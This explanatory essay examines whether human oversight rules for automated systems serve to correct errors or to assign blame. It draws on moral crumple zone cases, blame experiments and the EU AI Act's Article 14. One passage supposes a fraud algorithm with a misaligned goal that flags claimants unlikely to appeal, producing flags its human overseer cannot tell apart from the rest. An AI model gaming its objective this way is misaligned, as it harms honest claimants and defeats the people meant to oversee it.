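# Human oversight requirements: assigning responsibility or correcting system behavior

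## Two readings of human oversight requirements

A human oversight requirement is a legal rule that a person must be able to monitor, override or stop an automated system, or must take part in its decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how law treats people who work alongside algorithms, cites researcher Ben Green's count of more than forty such government policies. Lawyers and researchers disagree about what these rules do. Some think they exist so that a person catches and corrects the system's errors. Others think they mainly determine who is held responsible when the system does harm, which is often someone who could not have prevented it.

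In a hypothetical case that illustrates the disagreement, a welfare agency buys an algorithm that scores benefit claims for fraud. By law, an official must approve the algorithm's flag before the agency can stop a payment. One benefits officer receives about 120 flags in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. Her screen shows a risk score and a one-line reason, but not the payroll records behind them. The algorithm misclassifies a single payment of back wages as a steady second income. The officer approves the flag, and a family loses its income until it wins an appeal eleven weeks later.

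On the correction reading, the officer's job under the statute was to stop flags like this one, so the requirement failed in this case. The officer could have rejected the flag (output correction), which would have spared this family but left the algorithm unchanged. Changing how the algorithm treats back pay (system correction) would stop it from flagging such families at all. The statute gives the officer power only over outputs.

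On the responsibility reading, the rule had its main effect when she clicked "approve", because there is now a named official who made the decision. The agency can point to her, and the software company can maintain that its product only gave advice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that draws lessons for AI from industrial and transport disasters, describes a general pattern in which "human-in-the-loop" arrangements move liability to users and contractors, while providers disclaim the harm that follows. This account of how organisations behave may be right even if no legislator ever wanted that result, so the question of what oversight rules are "for" needs to be split into what legislators intend and how organisations use the rules.

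### Stated purpose, legal effect, practical effect

People who defend the correction reading usually cite what the drafters wrote, while those who defend the responsibility reading usually cite what happened after an accident. Both can be right because they are answering different questions.

The stated purpose of a rule is what its drafters said it is for, as shown by the text, the recitals and the legislative record. Its legal effect is whom it binds and whom it exposes to claims or penalties. In the benefits case, this depends on whether the statute puts a duty on the officer or only on the agency, and whether the family can sue the officer, the agency or the company. The rule's practical effect is what actually changes because of it. In the benefits case, this includes how many wrong flags officers stop and whom the agency disciplines when they miss one. Experiments, audits and case histories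 provide the evidence for practical effects.

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires oversight to aim to "prevent or minimise the risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording is good evidence that oversight has a corrective purpose, but not that overseers catch mistakes. Likewise, an experiment in which overseers missed most errors would not change what the drafters intended.

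Something similar to the benefits case happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. Crootof and colleagues describe how the agency's MIDAS system flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. If claimants didn't answer, the system charged them and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

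That commitment was plainly meant to correct errors, and the numbers give some support to human review, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the unreviewed ones in ways that explain part of the gap. But 44 percent of the reviewed accusations were still wrong, and a person had now approved each of them. Crootof and colleagues observe that error correction often overlaps with accountability, because the supervisor is the last person able to affect the outcome. They do not report that Michigan blamed its reviewers, but a rule that makes someone the last check on errors also exposes her to blame for the errors that get through. If she lacks the time or information to catch them, she corrects fewer errors but remains just as exposed to blame. So a rule meant to correct errors can still allocate blame in practice, even when everyone acts in good faith.

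### The parties, and four senses of "responsible"

Under the EU AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the benefits case, the software company is the provider and the welfare agency is the deployer.

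The overseer is the natural person whom the deployer assigns to watch the system and intervene. Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". (The sentence opens the same way in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.) The benefits officer has the authority to refuse a flag but hardly the necessary support, given four minutes and no payroll records. The word "operator" can mislead because the Act uses it for providers, deployers, importers and other parties in the supply chain, while writers on accidents use it for the person at the controls.

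When people ask who is responsible for the family's loss, they may mean any of four things.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the loss. The officer's approval was a cause, since the payments would have continued without it. The algorithm's misreading of back pay, the company's failure to test for it, and the agency's decision to allow four minutes per flag were also causes. Because so many things count as causes in this sense, identifying one of them does little to establish who is to blame.

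Moral responsibility requires more. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on how decision support affects overseers, gives the usual two conditions: the person's action must causally contribute to the outcome, and the person must understand the decision situation well enough. In its drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This finding concerns how overseers see themselves, and a manager or a court may see them differently. The benefits officer meets the causal condition but arguably doesn't meet the second, because nobody showed her the records that would have revealed the mistake.

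Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for harm or breach. It can fall on someone who did nothing morally wrong. The agency might owe the family eleven weeks of back payments whether or not any individual was at fault, and the officer might owe nothing.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The officer might have to account for her approval to a supervisor, and the head of the agency to a parliamentary committee. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish answerability, the obligation to give reasons, from blameworthiness, which makes someone a fitting target of resentment. They argue that a person can owe an explanation for harm because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if she is not at fault. They mean whoever sets the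 terms on which an AI agent acts, which in the benefits case would be the agency's managers more than the officer. They also hold that the deployer must still assign a competent overseer and the provider must still ship a system that people can oversee.

The two readings also differ in timing. The correction reading concerns prospective responsibility, the obligation to guard against a harm before it happens, while the responsibility reading mostly concerns retrospective responsibility, which a person bears afterwards. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that retrospective responsibility depends on prospective responsibility and takes its scope from it. If Duff is right, the two readings are harder to separate than they look. It makes sense to ask the officer why she missed a wrong flag because she was told that catching them was her job. The same principle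 limits what anyone may fairly ask of her, so if her job never included checking payroll records, missing what they contained is not her failure.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four responsibility gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In gaps of moral accountability and of public accountability, nobody can explain why the system did what it did. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The sign-off rule in the benefits case gives everyone a person to blame, however unfairly, but it puts someone in a position to prevent harm only if the officer has enough information to refuse a bad flag. The two readings disagree largely about how often oversight rules provide someone to blame without putting anyone in a position to prevent harm.

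### In the loop and on the loop

Oversight rules also differ in the role they give the person. A person "in the loop" is a necessary step in each decision, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and may intervene. Writers use both terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining them by what would happen if the person did nothing.

A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect when she does nothing. Baum and Laux call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. She is on the loop if the decision goes ahead even when she does nothing. Her involvement is then corrective, and she is like a switch that can redirect a process that runs without her. They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level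 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. On the scale, this is just one more increment of machine authority, but it reverses what happens when the human does nothing.

The benefits officer is in the loop, because Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, even one that has become routine. If the statute had let payments stop automatically unless an official objected within 48 hours, she would be on the loop.

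People on the loop can act at different times. An official might watch flags as they come in and block one before it takes effect. They might instead review last month's flags and ask for the algorithm to be retrained, or set limits in advance, such as a ban on flagging any claim with a single unusual payment. Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. Only blocking a live flag changes the decision at hand. Periodic review and advance limits change later decisions, so they are closer to system correction.

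Contrary to ordinary usage, Baum and Laux hold that human oversight always means being on the loop. The overseer must also be systematically prepared and able to monitor and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the system's risks. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux apply this distinction to two EU provisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and its natural reading calls for a person in the loop. The AI Act's demand for effective oversight calls for a prepared person on the loop, which they think may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves decisions perfunctorily.

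They may well be right, but they don't mention one advantage of a gate. If the officer is ill or overwhelmed, no family loses its income, whereas with a switch her absence lets every wrong flag through. One person can also hold both positions, as the officer would if she approved flags and watched for patterns in them. Baum and Laux regard that as a design problem, since someone who runs a process tends to lose critical distance from it and becomes more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

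In this taxonomy, "corrective" describes a person's causal position, not why a legislature created that position. The position probably affects who takes the blame. Requiring a person to approve every decision creates a record of who approved each one, whereas anyone who blames a person monitoring the system "on the loop" has to show that she should have intervened.

### What else the person might be there for

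Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might want a human in the loop to play, including catching errors and taking responsibility for them.

- Corrective: the person improves the system's results. A physician who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions adjusts a risk estimate that assumed one would be available. Fixing plain factual errors, as in Michigan, and countering bias also belong here.
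- Resilience: the person is a backstop when the system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons that make a decision acceptable or open to challenge, for instance to a prisoner whom a board has refused parole.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect for whoever is subject to the decision. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traces the EU's restrictions on automated decisions to a worry about treating people as objects.
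- Accountability: the person bears legal or moral responsibility. A physician who gets advice from diagnostic software and keeps the final say can fairly carry it. So, less fairly, can a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it.
- Stand-in: the person is proof that somebody did something about automation, as when an agency answers a scandal by announcing that a human now looks at every file.
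- Friction: the person slows things down. A regulator could require human approval of each high-frequency trade.
- "Warm body": the person keeps a job. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers to speak of "augmented" intelligence, which assists doctors.
- Interface: the person helps others use the system, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details into specialised software.

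The paper calls its typology illustrative and does not measure how often lawmakers want each role. It reports that policymakers rarely state which role they have in mind, and its first recommendation to regulators is to do so. For many rules, then, the stated purpose may lack detail or be missing, and inferring it from the rule's practical effect is guesswork.

Correcting system behavior and assigning responsibility are not the only reasons to require human oversight. A legislature might require the benefits officer's approval because it thinks no family should lose its income without a person considering their case, even if her review made the decisions no more accurate and nobody ever had to answer for them. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator may want a person in the loop whether or not this improves performance, or even if it makes performance worse. A single requirement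 can also serve several purposes, since one person often fills several roles at once. The officer corrects some mistaken flags, answers for those she misses, slows the process down and gives the agency something to show its critics. The most important role can vary from rule to rule, and it can also differ between a rule as written and the same rule in practice.

A system is harder to correct when the fault lies in its goal. A misaligned goal is one that a system pursues, by design or through training, and that differs from what its makers, its users or the law intend. For example, if training rewarded the fraud algorithm for money recovered, it could learn to flag the claimants least likely to appeal, honest or not. Those flags would look like all the others on the officer's screen.

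## What a moral crumple zone is and when one forms

If one of those flags cost an honest family its income, the benefits officer would be easy to blame, although nothing on her screen could have warned her. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls people in this position moral crumple zones. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* appeared as a preprint in 2016 and as a journal article in 2019. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

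Elish's definition has three parts. First, several people and machines share control, including designers, managers and regulators who may be far from the accident, so the operator has only limited control. Second, the public or an institution concentrates the blame on one person, usually the operator. Third, the technology's reputation is protected because the operator appears to be the faulty component. Elish holds that a moral crumple zone can form unintentionally as well as intentionally.

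Applying the term requires judging how much control the operator had and how much blame would have been fair. An operator who had full control and made a bad mistake is not a moral crumple zone, however much blame she gets. The term describes an unfair outcome, but using it doesn't prove that the outcome was unfair.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that draws heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup systems started. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. A test two days earlier had left other valves closed, which made some backup pipes useless, and no indicator in the control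 room showed this.

The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems and recommended more attention to how people and control systems interact. But it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who set them up to fail. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the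 reactor running, and the control room's designers had left out a reading that the operators badly needed.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed data, so it disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

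Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots helps explain why the pilots of Flight 447 were blamed. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and by that measure the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction. She thinks the main causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, but certification does not cover that interaction, so only the pilots could be found at fault. American aviation rules also tend to direct blame toward pilots, since they make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. French investigators cited the system's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's responses, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already noticed that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but not yet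 on this plane.

The Air France case is harder for Elish's argument. She grants that the pilots had enough information to react and could, in theory, have recovered easily. Her claim that they lacked control rests on how automation had affected them beforehand. The two junior pilots had spent most of their hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses, skills decay when a machine does the flying, and people perform badly when a system hands them control in an emergency. Someone could accept all of this and still consider much of the blame fair, on the grounds that any airline pilot should be able to recover from a stall. That objection is weaker for Three Mile Island, where the operators lacked a basic measurement.

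In both cases, Elish's evidence about blame consists of news reports, official documents and a documentary. She uses them to illustrate a pattern and doesn't count how often coverage blamed operators or anyone else.

### Why the Therac-25 was different

Elish says that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician rapidly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, and the technician would then give another dose. The technician's typing helped cause the overdose, just as the operators' actions helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island. But patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the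 overdoses to a computer mistake.

Elish draws out three differences.

- **Timing.** Crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.
- **What the operator could see.** Therac-25 technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction except from patients who felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The Air France pilots had the information, but in Elish's view the system had left them poorly placed to act on it.
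- **Whether the machine worked as designed.** The Therac-25 did not. In the other two cases the system performed as its designers intended, and the trouble lay in the design.

A single counterexample that differs in all three ways cannot show which of them matters. Still, the point about visibility suggests that an operator who can see a little is more exposed to blame than one who can see nothing. A human oversight requirement tends to give someone this kind of partial view and a button for intervening. If it also gives her the time and information to use the button well, she has real control and no moral crumple zone forms.

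The benefits officer's case meets two of these conditions. She can see a score and a short reason, and the algorithm may be doing just what its designers intended. Her case doesn't meet the timing condition, because mistakes over benefits tend to surface slowly through appeals and audits, as Michigan's did. That gives investigators time to find the fault in the software, so on Elish's account she may be less likely to be blamed than an operator whose accident is reported the same day.

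### Terms that people confuse with it

A scapegoat is someone whom others choose to blame, often knowing the blame is undeserved. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the structure of the system can deflect responsibility onto the operator without anyone choosing to. The investigators who found that the autopilot had not malfunctioned were applying a certification standard, and they could have reached that finding without wanting to protect Airbus.

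"Liability sponge" and "liability sink" concern legal exposure. Elish mentions that operators tend to become liability sponges. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), a paper on the different senses of responsibility, separates the legal problem from the moral one. An operator can become a liability sink because she is often the easiest person to sue. She becomes a moral crumple zone when people hold her morally responsible for a wider failure. In the paper's account, whether that is unfair depends on whether she understood the situation and whether she could practically have acted differently. Legal liability and moral blame can fall on different parties. For example, an employer might pay all the damages for a nurse whom the whole hospital blames.

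A rubber stamp is a person who approves outputs without judging them. Rubber-stamping happens before any harm occurs, and a crumple zone forms afterwards. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests that operators absorb blame especially where "human-in-the-loop" requirements amount to rubber-stamping. But many rubber stamps never face blame because nothing goes visibly wrong, and the Air France pilots, who struggled to control the aircraft until it hit the water, were not rubber stamps.

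Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, to mean describing a system as having a human in the loop to present it in the best possible light, whatever that person actually contributes. Companies and commentators can promote a system this way whether or not there has been an accident. Doing so could make a crumple zone more likely, since people who believe a human was in charge will probably look for that human when something fails.

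In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves blame, while in a crumple zone, people blame somebody anyway. Elish presents the two as compatible, with operators absorbing responsibility when gaps arise. But a crumple zone can also form without a gap. At Three Mile Island, the managers who kept the reactor running were plausible candidates for blame, but the public focused on the wrong people. Whether there is a gap affects the remedy, because redirecting blame only helps if someone deserves it.

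### From accidents to oversight requirements

Critics of human oversight often use Elish's concept to argue against laws that require it. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. People then blame the nurse who has become the human in the loop for missing the mistake, rather than blaming the chatbot. The example is plausible, but it goes further than Elish's evidence. She writes that her article deals with cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and that theories of legal liability are outside its scope. She suspects, however, that these perceptions affect formal decisions through media coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

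Nor are her cases about oversight mandates. Power plants and airlines had operators long before anyone proposed an AI law. She even suggests that a crumple zone can form around people with no oversight role, such as the drivers who kept running into the back of Google's test cars. The company's announcements put the fault on human drivers, although the cars may have been driving in a way that the people behind them didn't expect. To conclude that oversight requirements produce crumple zones, one would have to add several premises:

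- The requirement puts a person near the system, or gives her a duty, that she would not otherwise have had.
- In practice, she lacks the time, information or authority to prevent the harm, even if the law says she must have them.
- Observers blame her more because of her role, and by more than her control would justify.
- The provider or deployer gets less blame as a result.
- Courts, employers or regulators turn that blame into penalties, if the claim is about more than reputation.

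Experiments on blame can test the claims about observers. Researchers give people a short invented case, called a vignette, vary one detail at random and compare the answers. Testing whether overseers can prevent harm or suffer penalties requires evidence about human performance and legal outcomes, respectively.

### Blame when a human and a machine both fail

The most direct test is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to monitor the first and intervene after an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, only the secondary driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian. In others, both did, because the primary driver stayed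 on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver didn't intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

When only one driver erred, participants put most of the blame on that driver, and it made little difference whether the driver was human or machine. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less if its partner was human, even though the machine made the same mistake. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine driver received a rating of 68 when its backup was also a machine and 57 when its backup was a person. In the second, a machine that made the same mistake received 76 when driving alone and 60 with a human backup.

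In the second study of the preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a passenger in a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian received a blame rating of 33, while a person assigned to monitor the car received 70. Assigning someone to monitor the car roughly doubled the blame on that person and reduced the rating for the car or its manufacturer by about 16 points. This is good evidence that people in an oversight role receive more blame, and that some of it would otherwise fall on the company.

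The size of the effect is less certain. In the first two studies, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale when both had erred. The gap fell to 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and to under 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Awad and colleagues count the last result as a replication, since the difference was statistically reliable and had the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups. But a gap that small is weak support for their prediction that juries will let car manufacturers off too easily. For a further study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the published article reports a gap of under 4 points, while the preprint, which analysed more participants, reports no significant difference.

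The vignettes also leave out the central feature of a crumple zone, a human with little control over the outcome. The human backup could have swerved and didn't, so participants may have been right to blame her. A proper test of Elish's idea would vary how much the backup could see and do while keeping the crash the same.

### Blame for disagreeing with the machine

Medical experiments raise a different problem for overseers, which arises when a doctor departs from the machine's advice. In a study published in *NEJM AI* and summarised in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. In a case involving a missed brain bleed, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Half did when an AI system had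 also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls this an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic. Telling participants about the system's errors helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

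This is mixed evidence for a moral crumple zone. When the human and the machine both failed, as they did at Three Mile Island, jurors were no harsher on the radiologist than when no AI was involved. They were harsher only when the AI was right. Since the jurors decided only whether the radiologist was liable, it is unclear whether they would have preferred to blame the company that made the software.

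Two experiments used stories about chemotherapy to separate a physician's choice of treatment from her response to an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American laypeople and added 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts have no lay jury and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

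Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended standard care, American laypeople gave an average of 5.45 to a physician who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The physician who rejected the advice also gave an unusual dose, however, which may explain part of the gap. When both physicians gave the unusual dose, the one who followed the AI's advice averaged 5.16 and the one who went against it averaged 4.74. German physicians judged similarly, but German laypeople's ratings of these two did not reliably differ. The gaps are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale.

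If overseers expect this pattern, they have a reason to agree with the machine. A doctor who overrides a correct output risks a harsher judgement than if she had worked alone, while one who approves a wrong output can point out that the machine missed the problem too. Fear of blame could therefore weaken an oversight rule meant to correct errors, because such a rule needs people willing to disagree with the system.

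Employers can also influence how much blame falls on an overseer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors judged a similar case, with variations in how the radiologist worked with the AI. The researchers concluded that a different workflow can lower the radiologist's risk. Co-author Brian Sheppard, quoted in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, thinks such findings could help hospitals decide whether to direct their doctors to follow a certain workflow. That decision would affect how harshly others judge the doctors. In Penn State's account, Bernstein warns that perceptions of AI are changing quickly, so results like these may become outdated.

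### How overseers judge themselves, and when people blame the company

Overseers may also blame themselves. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 participants watched ten simulated flights and chose an action whenever something went wrong. A simulated AI left each group either all six possible actions or only four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

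An apparent choice was enough to make people feel responsible, even though none of the options on the last flight would have saved the drone. This resembles a moral crumple zone as the overseer would experience it. Participants whom the system gave no choice seem to have noticed this and excused themselves, but they rated the developer no more responsible than other participants did. The drones were simulated and the participants were not trained overseers. The researchers also didn't ask about the deployer, which in a real case would probably have decided how much choice the overseer had.

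In other experiments, the scenario includes the company, and participants often judge the operator less harshly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) added a developer to the chain of events leading to a harm. Participants' ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they judged the human user less harshly, most clearly when the AI had a medium degree of agency. They readily held the developer causally responsible, and about equally so whether it had ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit or had never run any.

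This supports part of Elish's explanation but also limits it, because the tendency to blame the nearest human is not fixed. If blame depends on who appears in the story, news coverage that shows only the operator will tend to produce a crumple zone, and coverage that describes the developer's decisions may prevent one.

If the law doesn't allow people to blame an AI, they also won't necessarily blame the company behind it instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors first divided fault in invented cases involving generative AI, and assigned some to the AI system in only 97 of 389 usable responses. They did so more often in the two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm (40 and 37 percent of responses) than in the two where it had not (16 and 10 percent). One participant reduced the AI's share because it was "up to the deployer to teach it". But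 when jurors reassigned fault in a second phase, some of what they had put on the AI moved to the victim or the user.

### What vignettes can show about courts

Researchers assign the versions of a story at random, so they can be fairly confident that the detail they changed caused the difference in judgements. The monitoring role in the car studies and the AI's correct finding in the radiology study changed people's judgements. Awad and colleagues add that the best-known gaps between hypothetical and real behaviour concern what people would do themselves, and that judgements about third parties may carry over better to real cases.

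Verdicts are much harder to predict, because a vignette states who erred, while the parties in a trial often dispute this. Jurors also hear competing experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Awad and colleagues accept that expert witnesses and careful instructions can reduce bias but doubt that these remove it. A blame rating of 70 out of 100 has no fixed equivalent in damages, and a radiologist whose decision scores 4.7 for reasonableness might still win. The German physicians in the chemotherapy study were closer to the people whose opinions matter in German courts, but they too read a vignette with no hospital records or opposing expert.

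Vignettes also start after what may be the most important decision about blame, the choice of which people and companies to put in the story. A lawyer makes a similar choice when deciding whom to sue. In the benefits case, the family might sue only the agency, and then no juror would have to decide how much of the eleven weeks was the officer's fault.

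## What the drafters of the EU AI Act said oversight is for

The written record is a better guide to why legislators required oversight than evidence about how jurors and newspapers assign blame. For the EU AI Act, that record runs from ethics guidelines in 2019 to the adopted law in 2024. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend and adopt them. The articles of the final law are binding. The recitals, numbered paragraphs before the articles, give reasons but create no duties of their own.

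### From ethics guidelines to a legal duty

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists "human agency and oversight" and accountability as two of seven separate requirements for trustworthy AI. An organisation that named someone to answer for its system would therefore have dealt with accountability but not yet with oversight. The guidelines' pilot checklist also includes a question on whether organisations had taken safeguards against "overconfidence in or overreliance on the AI system". The Commission's advisers therefore knew, two years before it proposed the AI Act, that people might defer to machines.

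The early documents gave protecting human autonomy as a reason for oversight, which the Act's article on oversight leaves out. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that both the guidelines and the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which set out options for legislation, tied oversight to human autonomy. The White Paper said that oversight helps ensure a system "does not undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects".

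The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence gave four examples of human oversight. In the first, which closely resembles the benefits case, only a human might reject an application for social security benefits. In the second, a machine might reject a credit card application immediately if a person could review the decision afterwards. Someone might also monitor a driverless car and stop it if it became unsafe, or designers might build in limits, such as making a car stop operating in poor visibility.

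In the White Paper, the Commission worried that victims might struggle to trace damage caused by AI back to a person, which they must do to win most claims based on fault. On the responsibility reading, an overseer solves this problem by being the person victims can find. But the Commission asked whether the law should make it easier for victims to prove their case, and didn't propose oversight as the solution. It also wrote that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, and treated who should pay for damage as a separate question. This is fairly good evidence of what the Commission thought in 2020, though it doesn't show what Parliament or the Council thought later.

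The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Its impact assessment estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk and so fall under the oversight duty. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as education, credit scoring and public services. A system that helps decide whether a family keeps its benefits would probably count as high-risk.

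The proposal already mentioned automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, looked for the reason and found very little. The proposal noted that the Council had called in October 2020 for greater efforts against the risk of bias, but that discussion was generic, and two later recitals on the subject gave no examples of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could not establish why the drafters chose automation bias and left out others, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

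Parliament gave a fuller explanation in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote. It warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that using a human in the loop "as a corrective mechanism is not feasible in all cases". It cited experiments in which the AI ended up with more autonomy than its designers intended, while people missed chances to practise their skills. Parliament concluded that high-risk systems needed safety by design and "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training" to overcome this bias. It saw oversight as a means of correction that could fail, and tried to say what would make it work. The recitals of the final Act include neither the warning nor the reference to experiments.

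The stated aim of Article 14 seems to have changed little during drafting. In an earlier version on Algolia's *Article 14* page, oversight is to "aim at preventing or minimising the risks", which differs from the adopted wording only in grammar. There was more debate about who should carry out oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier report that legislators discussed shifting a significant part of it to users and deployers, but the final Article 14 still places its duties on providers. Passing up such an obvious opportunity suggests that the main goal was not to move blame away from the companies that build AI.

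Two recitals in the adopted Act explain what oversight is for. Recital 27, quoted in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, repeats the 2019 guidelines' idea of AI as "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy" and that humans can control and oversee. The Act therefore keeps the autonomy rationale, but only in a recital. Recital 73 is more practical. It says people should be able to oversee how systems function, "ensure that they are used as intended" and make sure their impacts are addressed throughout the system's life. Andrews quotes this wording in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* but attributes it to Article 14. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide when to step in. Neither recital gives assigning blame as a reason for oversight.

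### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Because of that word, a design that merely leaves room for a human signature would not meet the requirement.

Paragraph 2 states the aim quoted earlier, to "prevent or minimise the risks", which covers risks from both intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It applies "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and documentation. The drafters thus presented the overseer as an additional layer of protection against risks that the other safeguards don't prevent, without claiming that she would catch all of them.

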